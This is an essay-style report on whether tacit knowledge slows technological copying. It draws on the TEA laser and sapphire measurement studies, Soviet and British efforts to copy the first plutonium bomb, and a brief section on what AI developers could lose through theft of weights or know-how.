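# Tacit knowledge as a barrier to copying technology, from the atomic bomb to AI

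## What tacit knowledge is and how it could protect a technological lead

Tacit knowledge is skill or judgement that people have not fully put into words, and perhaps could not. People learn it mainly through practice and contact with those who have it, as an apprentice learns a trade. Sociologists, historians and intelligence analysts have used the idea to explain why a country that has a rival's papers may still take years to build what they describe. If they are right, a technological lead (the time by which the first developer of something is ahead of the next) depends on skilled people as well as secrets.

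The atomic bomb is the usual example. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, gave the courier Harry Gold a package for Soviet intelligence. According to Donald MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), it contained Fuchs's attempt at a comprehensive description of the plutonium bomb that the United States would test a month later and then drop on Nagasaki, with a detailed diagram. Fuchs had worked closely on the bomb's core, so the information was about as good as a spy could provide, but the Soviet team still needed four years to explode its copy.

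Such a package could leave out practical skill. Someone could learn the shape of a block of explosive from a drawing and still be unable to cast it without cracks or bubbles, which Los Alamos itself had found very hard. Fuchs could perhaps have written down some of what was missing if he had had more time. But he probably did not know all of it, because other people at the laboratory did the casting, and they might have struggled to explain it too.

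### Knowing more than one can tell

In their chapter on the bomb, MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi distinguish explicit from tacit knowledge mainly by how people can pass it on. Explicit knowledge is information or instructions that people can put into words or symbols, and can therefore store, copy and share by impersonal means such as documents or computer files. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that nobody has fully put into words or symbols, and perhaps nobody can, so documents and files alone will not transfer it. Their everyday example is riding a bicycle, which most people know how to do but could not explain in writing. An adult teaches a child by showing what to do and offering encouragement while the child wobbles and falls. The definition covers both knowledge that nobody has fully written down and knowledge that nobody can, which are very different conditions.

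The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who emigrated to Britain and turned to philosophy. He developed it in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) and *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), where he summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". His motives were partly political. According to Michael Aaron Dennis's article in a CIA journal, *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Polanyi feared that governments would take over directing science, and in 1940 he helped found a Society for the Freedom of Science. If research depends on knowledge that only researchers have, a ministry can't use that knowledge to plan research.

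In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) distinguishes attending to a thing from relying on it while attending to something else. A cyclist attends to the ride while relying on many small muscle movements, which the cyclist knows only through the ride they produce. Concentrating on those movements disrupts the ride, just as a batsman who looks at the bat misses the ball.

Polanyi argued that people can teach a skill without being able to put all of it into words. He thought a lesson works only when the pupil makes an intelligent effort to get from the instruction to the act, and in doing so discovers something the teacher was unable to say. He granted that motion studies can identify some of the movements in a skill. But the rider could ride before anyone did the study, and practising the movements separately does not teach someone to combine them.

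Another of his examples was recognising a face, in this case Harry Gold's. When investigators showed Fuchs photographs of Gold, the courier, he hesitated to identify him. Fuchs recognised Gold only when they showed him a film of Gold walking.

### Relational, somatic and collective knowledge

The British sociologist Harry Collins admits in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* that his earlier writing conflated several distinct things. He began his work in the early 1970s by watching physicists try to build a new kind of laser. He recalled in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) that those who worked only from published articles failed because one electrical lead had to be short and nobody had thought to mention it.

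He now calls this kind of knowledge relational tacit knowledge. It is tacit only because somebody is keeping a secret or the expert does not realise what the learner needs to hear. Somatic tacit knowledge is the ability to do something physically without being able to describe how. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, as the rules of a language do, and people acquire it by taking part in that community's life. Most skills combine these kinds of knowledge. In the publisher's description of his 2010 book, keeping a bicycle upright is somatic, while riding it through traffic draws on collective knowledge of how other road users behave.

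Collins thinks that people can make relational knowledge explicit fairly easily, at least a bit at a time, so a manual could contain it once somebody had worked out what to include. He thinks somatic knowledge can also be explained in principle, though reading the explanation would not necessarily help a beginner stay upright on a bicycle. A machine built on the explanation might well do better than a reader. He thinks nobody can make collective knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", though he leaves open that a future scientific account of social life might change this. In his example, machines can do much of a master baker's work, but they do not supply the judgement of how far a finished loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable.

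How easily a rival can catch up depends partly on which kind of tacit knowledge it lacks. One employee can give away relational knowledge in an afternoon. A bodily skill takes practice to acquire, even after someone has explained it. Collective judgement is harder to copy, because the rival has to hire people from the community that has it or build a community of its own.

These are hard to tell apart from outside. Collins points out that they usually occur together and feel the same to a learner, who in every case has to spend time with someone who already has the knowledge. A historian looking back at a slow project has the same difficulty telling them apart, usually with less evidence.

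### From missing skill to lost time

Tacit knowledge could protect a technological lead because written instructions are incomplete. Documents leak or their owners publish them, and copying them costs almost nothing, but the recipient has to "repair" the instructions, in MacKenzie and Spinardi's word, with background skill. That goes well if the recipient comes from a similar technical culture. A copier who lacks the skill, and cannot work alongside people who have it, must create it again. MacKenzie and Spinardi see no reason in principle why this should be easier the second time. And since no complete description exists to check the result against, the copy may differ from the original even when the copier wanted a duplicate. Working through these problems takes time because it involves trials and failures.

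Dennis gives an example from before the war. Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley invented the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, and published many papers about it, but builders elsewhere often failed without one of Lawrence's students. Even Merle Tuve, who was among the best experimental physicists of the 1930s, brought in a Berkeley graduate when he decided to build a cyclotron in Washington, to make sure it worked.

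Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge probably will not stop a nuclear weapons programme, but it will make the programme fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer.

Even the claim that tacit knowledge delays copying should be qualified somewhat, because the second inventor knows from the start that the technology can be made to work. MacKenzie and Spinardi illustrate this by returning to the example of the bicycle. A child who watches an older sister ride doesn't learn how to balance, but does learn that riding is possible, and so won't conclude otherwise after falling three times. The second inventor often also knows which of several approaches worked.

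Skill can also be built into equipment. Dennis notes that in the early years of PCR, a method for copying DNA, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could get the reaction to work. Laboratories now buy a machine that does this. Sociologists call such a device a black box, meaning that the user gets the result without the skill once needed to produce it. Any protection that skill gives a technological lead therefore wears away over time, and there is no reason to expect this to happen at the same speed in bombs, jet engines and software.

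### What else slows a copier down

In the historical record, a project that lacked skill can look just like one that lacked something else. This is clearest with materials, because every nuclear weapons programme outside the United States had to produce its own fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that sustains the chain reaction) as well as design a bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that they cannot know how long the design work alone would have taken. A lack of machines, money or organisation raises the same problem. A large project needs an institution that can run it and politicians willing to authorise it, and a country with many good physicists can lack both.

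Weak incentives can also delay a copier. A government that sees no urgent use for a weapon will assign fewer people to it and finish later, however able those people are, and so will a company that expects little profit from a copy. Even a skilled copier can remain behind because the leader keeps improving its technology. If the copier perfectly reproduces a five-year-old design, it is still behind if the leader has released two better ones in the meantime.

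The rival explanation that is easiest to overlook is that the missing knowledge was explicit. It might have been ordinary metallurgy that the team had not read, or a specification in somebody's safe. MacKenzie and Spinardi raise the possibility, as an objection to their own account, that the physicists at Los Alamos simply lacked written knowledge from metallurgy and engineering. They think the historical record is evidence against this, but add that historians had not been looking for the difference between tacit and explicit knowledge.

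These factors can also hide the importance of skill. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, notes that an AI capability usually gets cheaper to reproduce after its first demonstration, as hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge of how it works spreads. A latecomer who catches up quickly in such a field may be no more skilled than the people who failed two years earlier, when the work was more expensive.

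### How researchers detect it

One way to find tacit knowledge is to ask experts how they work. MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories, and the designers among them described using judgement that went beyond their equations and computer programs. Such testimony is good evidence of what experts believe they rely on, but weaker evidence that nobody could do without them, since few people like to think they are replaceable. The bomb designers also had an interest in stressing judgement, because some of their testimony was part of a campaign against a ban on nuclear testing, and the ban looked more dangerous if bombs depended on judgement that only testing could train. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest taking the testimony with "a pinch of salt", but observe that the minority in the laboratories who favoured a ban did not deny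 the role of judgement either.

An expert's inability to explain a decision today also does not prove that the knowledge behind it can never be put into words. A patient interviewer, or an engineer with better instruments, might still uncover it.

The other way to find tacit knowledge is to look for people who had the documents and still failed, or succeeded only after years of work. This method doesn't rely on people's opinions of their own skill, but it identifies skill only by elimination. It attributes to tacit knowledge whatever delay is left after accounting for materials, money and other causes, and historians can seldom measure those causes well enough to subtract them. When researchers do find the missing piece, it may fit into a single sentence, as the laser's need for a short electrical lead did. In that case they have shown only that nobody had written the knowledge down, which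 is a much weaker finding than that it could not be written down.

In *Tacit knowledge and realism and constructivism in the writings of Harry Collins*, Pinch (2013) questioned some of Collins's empirical examples and the conclusions he drew from them. Cowan, David and Foray (2000) described *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* as a sceptic's guide to the term "tacit knowledge", which they hoped would lead other economists to use it more precisely.

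Quick success from documents alone would be strong evidence against the claim. A clean test would need a team that already had the materials and money, had no contact with the original developers, and lacked long experience in a related field, because such experience can also supply tacit skill. People who have run civilian nuclear reactors, for example, already know a good deal about handling plutonium. If teams that met these conditions regularly produced working copies in a small fraction of the time the original took, the documents would have been enough. Slow progress would be weaker evidence for the claim, because many other things can cause it.

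### What an AI developer could lose

In AI, a rival might want a developer's weights, its code or its know-how. Developers train a model by running a program over enormous amounts of data and gradually adjusting the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. Those numbers are the weights, which researchers at RAND define as all the learnable parameters that training produces. They are very expensive to produce because training uses a lot of compute, the processing power of large numbers of specialised chips, but they are stored as files. The code consists of the programs that prepare the data, train the model and run it once it is finished. Like the weights, it is explicit and easy to copy. Know-how is the practical knowledge of how to make all this work, some of it written down but kept private and some of it tacit. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing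 AI Algorithmic Insights*, note that a developer can keep weights together on secured servers, whereas techniques and design know-how are scattered across code, documents, conversations and employees' heads. A thief who takes the weights has the finished product, as if Fuchs had given Gold a working bomb and no diagram. To train a better model, the thief would still need compute, data and any know-how that the stolen files do not contain.

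## Lasers and sapphire crystals that other laboratories could not reproduce

The laser that needed a short electrical lead was the TEA (transversely excited atmospheric pressure) laser, a type of carbon dioxide laser. In the late 1960s many laboratories were trying to get more power out of gas lasers by raising the gas pressure. This was difficult because the current has to spread evenly through the gas, and at higher pressures it tends to concentrate in an arc. A Canadian defence laboratory avoided this by using pulses too short for an arc to build up, and by sending the current across the laser instead of along it, which kept the voltage manageable. The laboratory first ran the laser in early 1968, but the design stayed secret for two years, and most British physicists heard of it only in 1970.

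*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) put the cost of the equipment at £500 to £2,000, mostly for mirrors and instruments that any laser laboratory would already have had. Anyone who had built the simplest version could build another in a few days. A shortage of money or materials therefore can't explain much of the trouble other laboratories had.

In the summer of 1971, eighteen months after the first news of the laser, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He asked each laboratory to name others, then looked for any he had missed by sending a questionnaire to every British physics department and searching grant applications and papers that cited the first articles. He found none. He interviewed people at all seven laboratories, and later at the five North American laboratories that had helped bring the technique to Britain. Success was easy to recognise.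 Collins told Marcelo Fetz in the interview *Cracking the Crystal in STS* (2018) that a working laser made its target smoke or burst into flames.

Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished drafts and internal reports, although several had tried. Apart from the Canadian inventors, every laboratory that succeeded had learned from one that already had a working laser. Collins traced twelve such links. In four, somebody moved between laboratories for a long stay, and the others relied on visits and phone calls. When a first attempt after a visit failed, as it often did, the builders visited or phoned again. Collins also heard of two attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser, and both failed.

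Visitors could miss things because their hosts did not know what mattered either. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory realised, only because of previous experience, that another group's laser depended on the inductance of its transformer (how strongly it resists a change in current), which people had thought insignificant. Builders could also worry about things that didn't matter. One laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes, the metal parts that carry the current into the gas, and got the impression that it had to machine them very precisely, which it found impossible. Another British laboratory had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American one had done so with lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins estimated that the laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to each other.

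### The sapphire measurements

Collins later studied a measurement that took much longer to reproduce. An object's quality factor, or Q, measures how slowly it loses energy when it vibrates, so a bell with a high Q rings for a long time. Q is 2π times the energy stored in the vibration divided by the energy lost in one cycle.

For about twenty years Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University had reported Qs of up to 400 million for sapphire at room temperature. Physicists elsewhere wanted such a material for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors, because a mirror with a high Q adds less noise. But *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) reports that nobody outside Moscow had measured a Q above about 50 million in sapphire until the summer of 1999. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow had all tried, and some Western physicists doubted the Russian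 figures.

To measure Q, an experimenter hangs a small crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it vibrating with an electric field and uses a laser to track how the vibration dies away. At 40,000 vibrations a second, a crystal with a Q of 400 million takes about 37 minutes to lose half its amplitude. In his article, Collins gives a figure of tens of years, mistaking Q for a number of seconds. The thread, its clamp and the remaining air all drain energy from the crystal, so most mistakes make the Q look too low.

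In the summer of 1998 members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and shortly afterwards a Russian physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the Glasgow group spent three weeks trying twenty ways of suspending it without getting a Q much above 20 million. When they wrote to him, he looked in the Moscow notebooks and replied that this crystal was not as good as he had said, but they still trusted him because they had watched him work.

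He came back in June 1999 with another crystal. After ninety hours in the laboratory in one week, the group measured a Q above 100 million. They got a similar result from American-grown sapphire, so Russian crystals were not the only ones good enough. A member of the group later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

### Five reasons why knowledge fails to travel

Collins used the sapphire case to distinguish five kinds of knowledge that people can pick up on a visit but miss in a report. *Concealed knowledge* is what an expert keeps back or a journal has no room to print. The Glasgow group had pumped air out of the chamber for two and a half hours before every run. Checkhov pumped for half as long and accepted a poorer vacuum for all but the final measurement. Published reports seldom mention the pressure in trial runs, but it mattered here because success took so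 many trial runs.

*Mismatched salience* means that the two sides pay attention to different things, so the expert does not think to mention something that the learner does not think to ask about. The Glasgow researchers hung their crystals on threads about as long as those a full-size detector would use. Checkhov made his threads as short as possible, because a short thread is less likely to vibrate at the crystal's own frequency and draw energy from it. Collins admits that his categories are untidy, and that the vacuum and the thread could each go under either of these headings.

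*Ostensive knowledge* is knowledge that people can point to or feel but cannot convey in words or pictures, such as how much grease the thread needed where it touched the crystal. Too little made the thread stick and slip, and too much made the crystal wobble. The experimenters judged the amount by looking at the band of grease the thread left. Checkhov sometimes greased a thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow group copied the ear method and found that it worked only for people with the right kind of skin, so they recorded in their notebooks whose grease they had used.

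With *unrecognised knowledge*, the expert does something the right way without realising that it matters, and the visitor picks up the habit. Some TEA laser builders copied a design with a short lead and got a working laser without knowing why it worked. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000), an earlier version of the sapphire paper, gives the example of Stradivarius, whose apprentices learned to use his varnish long before anyone recognised that its properties mattered.

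*Uncognised knowledge* is the ability to do something without knowing how one does it, such as forming grammatical sentences in one's native language. Collins leaves open whether science will ever explain all such abilities. He thinks no uncognised knowledge passed between the Moscow and Glasgow groups, because they already shared the language of physics.

### Whether a longer manual would have been enough

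Much of what Glasgow learned would fit in a short list of instructions, and some of it was already in print. In a book published in English in 1985, Braginsky and two colleagues had written that it was important to have a fatty film, such as pork fat, where the thread touched the crystal. They had also included a drawing of a crystal on a very short thread, but Collins points out that a reader could easily assume it was not to scale. The Glasgow group had been using a different grease and long threads. A longer book would not necessarily have helped them, because they would still have had to work out which details to take literally.

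The leader of the Glasgow group said that they mostly learned patience from Checkhov. They used to accept a value after getting it several times in a morning, whereas he would spend days making tiny changes before he believed it. Collins suggests that experimenters should publish how many attempts a result took and how many it still takes. He makes up an example of a result that took 17 months and about 165 runs the first time, and now takes around seven runs. A reader with those figures would know not to give up after a week. The proposal is sensible, but it implies that people could have written down part of what Checkhov taught.

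The laser study nearly included a direct test of whether a laboratory could build a laser from written instructions alone. An American university laboratory set out to build one from a later article that gave scale drawings, photographs, part numbers and instructions for making a special cutting tool. But the laboratory first phoned the article's authors to check the tolerances, and after the call it decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium. Collins published his study before he knew whether the laser worked.

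A phone call carries only speech, so anything a builder learned by phone was something the other person could put into words once asked. In those cases, the builder lacked relational knowledge.

Some groups also managed with little or no help. Collins notes that a British defence laboratory and a French one built the more advanced version of the laser no more than six months after the Canadians. In July 1999, a month after the success in Glasgow, an Australian group briefly reported that it had independently matched the Russian sapphire result, using tungsten wire. In *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy*, Collins and Evans say scientists can gain tacit knowledge only through social interaction. That seems too strong, since a capable group can sometimes work out the skill for itself.

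The twenty years in the sapphire case are counted from the Russian measurements, and Collins mentions only "some years of effort" by Western groups to match them. He says that missing tacit knowledge caused at least some of the delay. Distrust also contributed. The Cold War had left Western physicists with few personal contacts through whom to judge the Russian work, and a group that doubts a result has less reason to keep trying after a failure. A poor crystal was partly responsible for the three wasted weeks in Glasgow.

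### How much the laser builders hid

Some of the laser builders were deliberately unhelpful. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article contains "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Others let visitors look around and answered their questions truthfully, but volunteered nothing. They admitted this to Collins only when he asked detailed technical questions.

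Collins blames rivalry for most of the lack of cooperation between the British universities. They feared that larger laboratories would take their ideas and get ahead. They made no new contacts when he told them who else was building the laser, or even when he passed useful news from one laboratory to another. The British defence laboratory was much more open, apparently because it was so far ahead that it had nothing to fear from the universities.

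Collins does not estimate how much of the delay came from concealment. Concealment probably explains much of why the early articles were useless to builders, since their main purpose was to establish who had been first. It explains less well the failures that followed open visits. The Canadians received visitors from all over the world, and one of the inventors calculated that he had travelled 86,000 miles in a year to talk about the laser. The developers also did not fully understand the laser. One told Collins that he had four contradictory theories of how the later version worked.

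Collins counts deliberately hidden tricks as tacit knowledge because a visit can reveal them, but he finds them philosophically uninteresting. The label is odd, since the person hiding a trick could explain it at any time. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, thinks these tricks deserve more attention because they show how unclear the boundary between tacit and explicit knowledge is. Whether a trick is hidden or simply unnoticed matters in practice to anyone copying a technology, because a bribe or a new employee can't reveal a trick that nobody has noticed.

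### How the skill became ordinary

The laser soon became easier to build. By 1974 two or three companies were selling versions of it, and one British laboratory had bought a laser after failing to build its own. Even the manufacturers relied on more than documents, because the Canadian laboratories gave companies that licensed their designs continuing advice as well as engineering drawings. P.N.D. Maggs, who had just finished a three-year studentship, then built a high-stability version at Essex University. In notes on *A high stability TEA CO2 laser system* (1976), he recalls trying to bring together everything people knew about TEA laser design in 1974. Four years after the laser was announced, a junior researcher could reasonably attempt this.

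Collins describes several ways this can happen. People can visit each other and learn what to ask, or scientists can discover why a habit works. A skill can also spread from person to person until most of a field has it, though nobody has written it down. Or somebody can turn the skill into a black box, which Collins thought would eventually happen to the sapphire measurement.

### Objections to Collins's evidence

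In 1983 the sociologists Michael Mulkay, Jonathan Potter and Steven Yearley argued that Collins had chosen quotations from his interviews to suit his case. Mulkay had refereed the laser paper and had told Collins that its subject was tacit knowledge, a term Collins had never heard. In the interview with Fetz, Collins replies that his quotations illustrate what scientists meant and are not the data themselves. He adds that his critics wanted to analyse ways of talking, and would have to interpret what people said to identify them.

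This criticism only slightly weakens the main finding about the laser, because a visitor could see which lasers worked. It is more serious for the account of how each laboratory learned, which depends heavily on people's memories. Collins had himself warned in 1974 that scientists often do not know where their ideas came from.

Pinch sees a tension between Collins's work on tacit knowledge and his idea of the experimenters' regress. The regress arises when scientists disagree about whether something exists. They cannot tell whether an experiment was done properly until they know the right result, and they need a proper experiment to find that out. But anyone who says that a group lacks the skill to get a result has to assume that the result is real. The laser result was obviously real. The sapphire result was less obviously so, and before 1999 the Western failures were equally consistent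 with the Russians being wrong.

*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a philosophical critique of Collins, questions whether the short lead was knowledge at all. If nobody knew that its length mattered, perhaps it was only a feature of the object that people happened to copy. If so, a rival who got hold of a working laser could reproduce the lead by measuring it, without meeting anyone. But copying the object was not always enough. One British group told Collins that it had built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, and that it gave up when the copy did not work.

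More recent evidence comes from psychology, where many researchers now try to publish every detail of their methods. In *Replication After Collins*, Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues (2025) followed sixteen Dutch-funded attempts to repeat earlier studies, and watched the work in six of them. The teams repeating the studies expected to follow the original instructions, but many had to ask the original authors what they meant. One researcher said that the original paper was good, but that her team could not have repeated its analysis without talking to the people who wrote it. Even protocols written to be open sometimes had to be explained in a video call. Researchers also learned some skills by imitation. One research assistant copied her supervisor to learn how to be cold enough to put participants under stress.

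These researchers were trying to share everything, which shows that instructions can be incomplete even when nobody is hiding anything. But many of the gaps were filled once somebody asked, as with the phone calls about the laser. When a replication failed, the team often could not tell whether it had done something differently or the original effect had been a fluke. Many teams agreed in advance on what would count as success, but those in one project still argued about it afterwards.

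The laser builders and the sapphire groups were specialists who already had most of the equipment they needed. They competed for grants and credit, but none of the laser builders reported being refused outright when they asked to visit another laboratory. The Canadian laser was no longer secret, and Braginsky's group had published its methods. The delays therefore show how long it took people to learn a skill when they could ask for help, though the answers were sometimes grudging. A copier who could not ask would probably have taken longer with the same staff and budget. But these were small groups with other work to do, and a government that badly wanted the result could have paid for many more attempts.

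## Soviet and British attempts to copy the first American plutonium bomb

After 1945 the Soviet Union and Britain both set out to copy the American plutonium bomb. The Soviet Union had Klaus Fuchs's documents, but nobody who had worked on the American project. Britain had written information and more than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, including Fuchs. The Soviet Union took four years and Britain took five, from 1947 to 1952, although Britain should have found the copying easier if skill spreads mainly through people.

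The Americans built the original bomb in about three years. The Soviet and British teams took longer, even though they knew from the start that it could be done. The physicists who planned the American bomb expected the design work to be simple once factories had supplied the plutonium or enriched uranium. According to MacKenzie and Spinardi, the first plans for Los Alamos allowed for 43 people. Within three years the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Most of the extra work was practical, such as shaping plutonium, casting explosives and getting them to detonate at the same instant.

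### The Soviet copy

Soviet physicists already understood the principle of the bomb. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), the historian David Holloway says that two of them, Yuli Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich, had worked out by 1941 that a bomb would need only kilograms of fissile material. In October 1941 a spy in London supplied a British report concluding that a bomb was feasible, but nobody in Moscow acted on it. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin approved a small research project in 1942, but he made the bomb his first priority only after Hiroshima.

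In the second half of 1945 Khariton and a few trusted colleagues received Fuchs's description of the American bomb. They had started on their own design, but decided that copying would be safer. Shamberg (2001), in *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, adds that Stalin and his aides did not trust their own scientists to produce an original design. The scientists also had reasons to be cautious. They told a story that Beria had listed who would be executed and who would be imprisoned if the first test failed. Holloway doubts that the list existed, but thinks the story shows how they saw their position.

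Khariton named 70 people he wanted for the new weapons laboratory and was asked why he needed so many. He eventually needed many times that number. A decree of June 1946 required experimental models by September 1947, but the laboratories started work only in the spring of 1947. The first Soviet test took place on 29 August 1949, about two years behind the government's timetable, but American officials were shocked that it had come so soon.

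The Soviet weapons laboratory had more trouble with manufacturing than with physics. Its chemical engineers had to devise their own way of casting large, uniform pieces of explosive, then test repeatedly that the pieces detonated evenly. The laboratory also had trouble with the electrical system that fired them all at once. In 1948 the project brought in General N. L. Dukhov, an experienced mechanical engineer, to lead the engineering, and a second senior engineer took over the firing system. MacKenzie and Spinardi quote one account that describes the scientists as "too inexperienced and amateurish" in mass production.

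Fuchs was a theorist, so he was a poor source on casting. But the Soviet Union also had informants in the explosives division at Los Alamos, and *Oscar Seborer* (Carr, 2020) describes two of them. David Greenglass was a machinist who knew how the laboratory cast its explosive charges, and Oscar Seborer worked in the group responsible for the firing circuits. Nobody has established what Seborer passed on, and Carr considers both men minor sources compared with Fuchs, but the Soviet team struggled with both casting and firing.

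The finished bomb differed only slightly from the American one. Holloway attributes the differences to the higher cost of making an exact copy, which has little to do with missing skill.

### Why the Soviet team repeated American experiments

Khariton said that Fuchs's information had not substantially reduced the amount of experimental work, and that Soviet scientists and engineers had to do "all the same calculations and experiments". MacKenzie and Spinardi cite this as evidence that the project was closer to reinvention than to copying. Khariton's account is good evidence that the team repeated the work, but they had at least two reasons to do so that were unrelated to tacit knowledge.

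The first was distrust. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, feared that the stolen material might have been fabricated to mislead him. Shamberg quotes Khariton and a colleague as saying that it took many experiments and calculations to establish that the description was authentic, and that they decided to use the American design only afterwards. Even a complete manual would have needed the same checking if the reader distrusted its source.

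The other reason was secrecy, since Kurchatov could not give his staff the answers without revealing that the documents existed. According to Holloway's interview with the Atomic Heritage Foundation, many of them believed that another Soviet group was working on the same problems, and Kurchatov gained a great reputation for scientific intuition. Decades later, people who thought they had made discoveries learned that Kurchatov had often already known the results.

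Nobody has worked out how much of the repetition each cause explains. The team probably gained a good deal of skill from repeating the experiments, whatever the reason, which makes the causes even harder to separate.

### The British copy

The United States cut Britain off from nuclear information in August 1946, and the following January a small committee of British ministers decided to build a bomb. William Penney, a mathematician who had joined Los Alamos in 1944, led the work. The British had agreed to leave their written records at Los Alamos, so former members of their mission there helped compile a working manual from memory, hoping to avoid "all the laborious Los Alamos work". Fuchs was especially helpful because he remembered the work extremely well, having reported it to Soviet intelligence. He had also taken papers out of the laboratory.

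The former Los Alamos staff could list the bomb's components and explain how it worked, but they knew much less about how to make the components. The British mission's members had worked in many parts of Los Alamos but not all, and their knowledge of plutonium metallurgy was "sketchy". None of them knew how to make a crucible that would not react with molten plutonium. The British felt confident about explosives, but even there the castings shrank unevenly and nobody found a way to stop it. The women who built the firing circuits had to practise new techniques until they had perfected them.

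Not all of the missing knowledge was tacit. The British had to repeat experiments because the detailed numerical results were in New Mexico, but those results were explicit and could easily have been carried to Britain. The crucibles are harder to classify, because someone in the American project knew how to make them and might have been able to explain the method to a visitor in an afternoon. The uneven castings look more like a shortage of skill, since the British had people who knew about explosives and still could not get the castings right.

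A British plan from November 1944 for a post-war atomic research establishment allowed for fewer than 400 staff to work on both reactors and weapons. At the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them working only on weapons. The last year of work was "a frantic race against time", in a phrase quoted by MacKenzie and Spinardi, and the British tested their bomb off Western Australia on 3 October 1952.

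By then the British bomb was no longer a copy of the American one. The Americans had assembled the Nagasaki bomb on the ground, but the British thought it unsafe to take off with a complete weapon and wanted the crew to finish assembling it in flight. They then began to worry about an accident during the assembly. Penney reluctantly changed the design in September 1950, and the team changed it again in 1951.

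MacKenzie and Spinardi treat the British change to the design as a failure to duplicate the original. That is a little unfair to the British, who had set themselves a stricter safety requirement and might have made the same change even if they had known everything about the American bomb. *First Waltz*, a history of the British weapon, attributes the British design to incomplete knowledge, the needs of British production and technologists' wish to modify things. The first British bomb was in some ways better than the American weapons of 1946; for example, it was much safer to load.

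The same history suggests that Britain, like the Soviet Union, relied too heavily on scientists at first. Penney's initial team included chemists and other mathematicians, but it is unclear whether the leading group contained many conventional engineers. A later assessment found the weapon sound in principle but "unpolished in the engineering sense", which made its parts slow and expensive to improve.

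### Why the returning staff did not make Britain faster

The British advantage was smaller than one would expect from the number of scientists who returned from Los Alamos. Penney had both formal knowledge and practical know-how, but *First Waltz* reports that most of the other Los Alamos veterans had taken other jobs. Fuchs and two colleagues were working on atomic energy at Harwell, the atomic research centre.

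Britain also tried less hard. Other parts of the government obstructed the release of skilled staff, and the country had fewer resources to spend on producing plutonium. Stalin told Kurchatov to spare no expense, and by 1951 more than 600,000 people were involved in the Soviet project in some way. Britain had better access to experienced people, but the Soviet Union made a much larger effort, so with only two cases, the time each project took can't show how much the returning staff helped. The difficulties the projects shared are more informative. Both teams had trouble with the same things, mainly explosives, detonation and the handling of unfamiliar materials, even though the British team had former Los Alamos staff to ask.

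France took about five years to develop its bomb, from 1955 to 1960, which is about as long as Britain took. French scientists had worked on producing fissile material during the war but not on designing weapons, and MacKenzie and Spinardi found no evidence that France copied an earlier bomb. This suggests that the British manual may not have saved much time, although France may have had an easier start because more information was public by then.

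The Soviet team also had more relevant experience than the phrase "documents only" implies. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) found that successful nuclear programmes almost never recruited foreigners for significant work, but often sent their own scientists abroad to train. Khariton had never seen the American bomb, but he had taken his doctorate at Cambridge under the nuclear physicist Ernest Rutherford, learning experimental physics in one of the laboratories where much of the subject began.

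### The time spent on plutonium and uranium

Most of the Soviet project's workforce was needed to produce fissile material, a task every foreign project faced. In August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where it would find enough uranium. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that about 200,000 of the project's 600,000 people were mining uranium in Eastern Europe, mainly in East Germany. Over 100,000 more were prospecting and mining in the Soviet Union, and over 200,000 worked in construction. That leaves roughly 100,000 for the weapons laboratory, the enrichment plants and the plutonium centre together. Problems with the first plutonium reactor shut it down for a year.

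If the plutonium was the last thing to arrive, the trouble with the explosives may not have delayed the Soviet bomb at all, because the engineers could solve it while they waited. The wait may therefore hide the effect of missing skill even more than MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest.

Some of the time spent on materials should also be counted as time lost to missing skill, because making fissile material takes skill. At the Soviet enrichment plant, Shamberg writes, machines broke down from the start and almost no highly enriched uranium came out. German specialists inspected the plant for a couple of days and had nothing to suggest. Beria gave the staff three months to fix it or go to prison, and had chemists brought in to help. The Soviet Union did not test its first uranium bomb until 1951. Carrigan gives a much later example from Iran. Engineers there had plenty of information about enrichment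 machines, but lost a significant number of them before tracing the fault to how technicians were handling the parts. The problem probably delayed them by weeks.

### Livermore and Pakistan

Two other cases come closer to separating the effect of skill from that of materials. In September 1952 the United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, which could draw on the national stock of fissile material. Staff with the right clearance could read everything Los Alamos had written down. But bad relations between the laboratories limited personal contact, and few of the new staff had designed weapons before.

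Livermore's first two tests, in March and April 1953, both failed. The first explosion was so weak that it left the test tower standing. A hydrogen bomb test in 1954 produced less than a tenth of the expected explosive force. The laboratory's first success came in March 1955.

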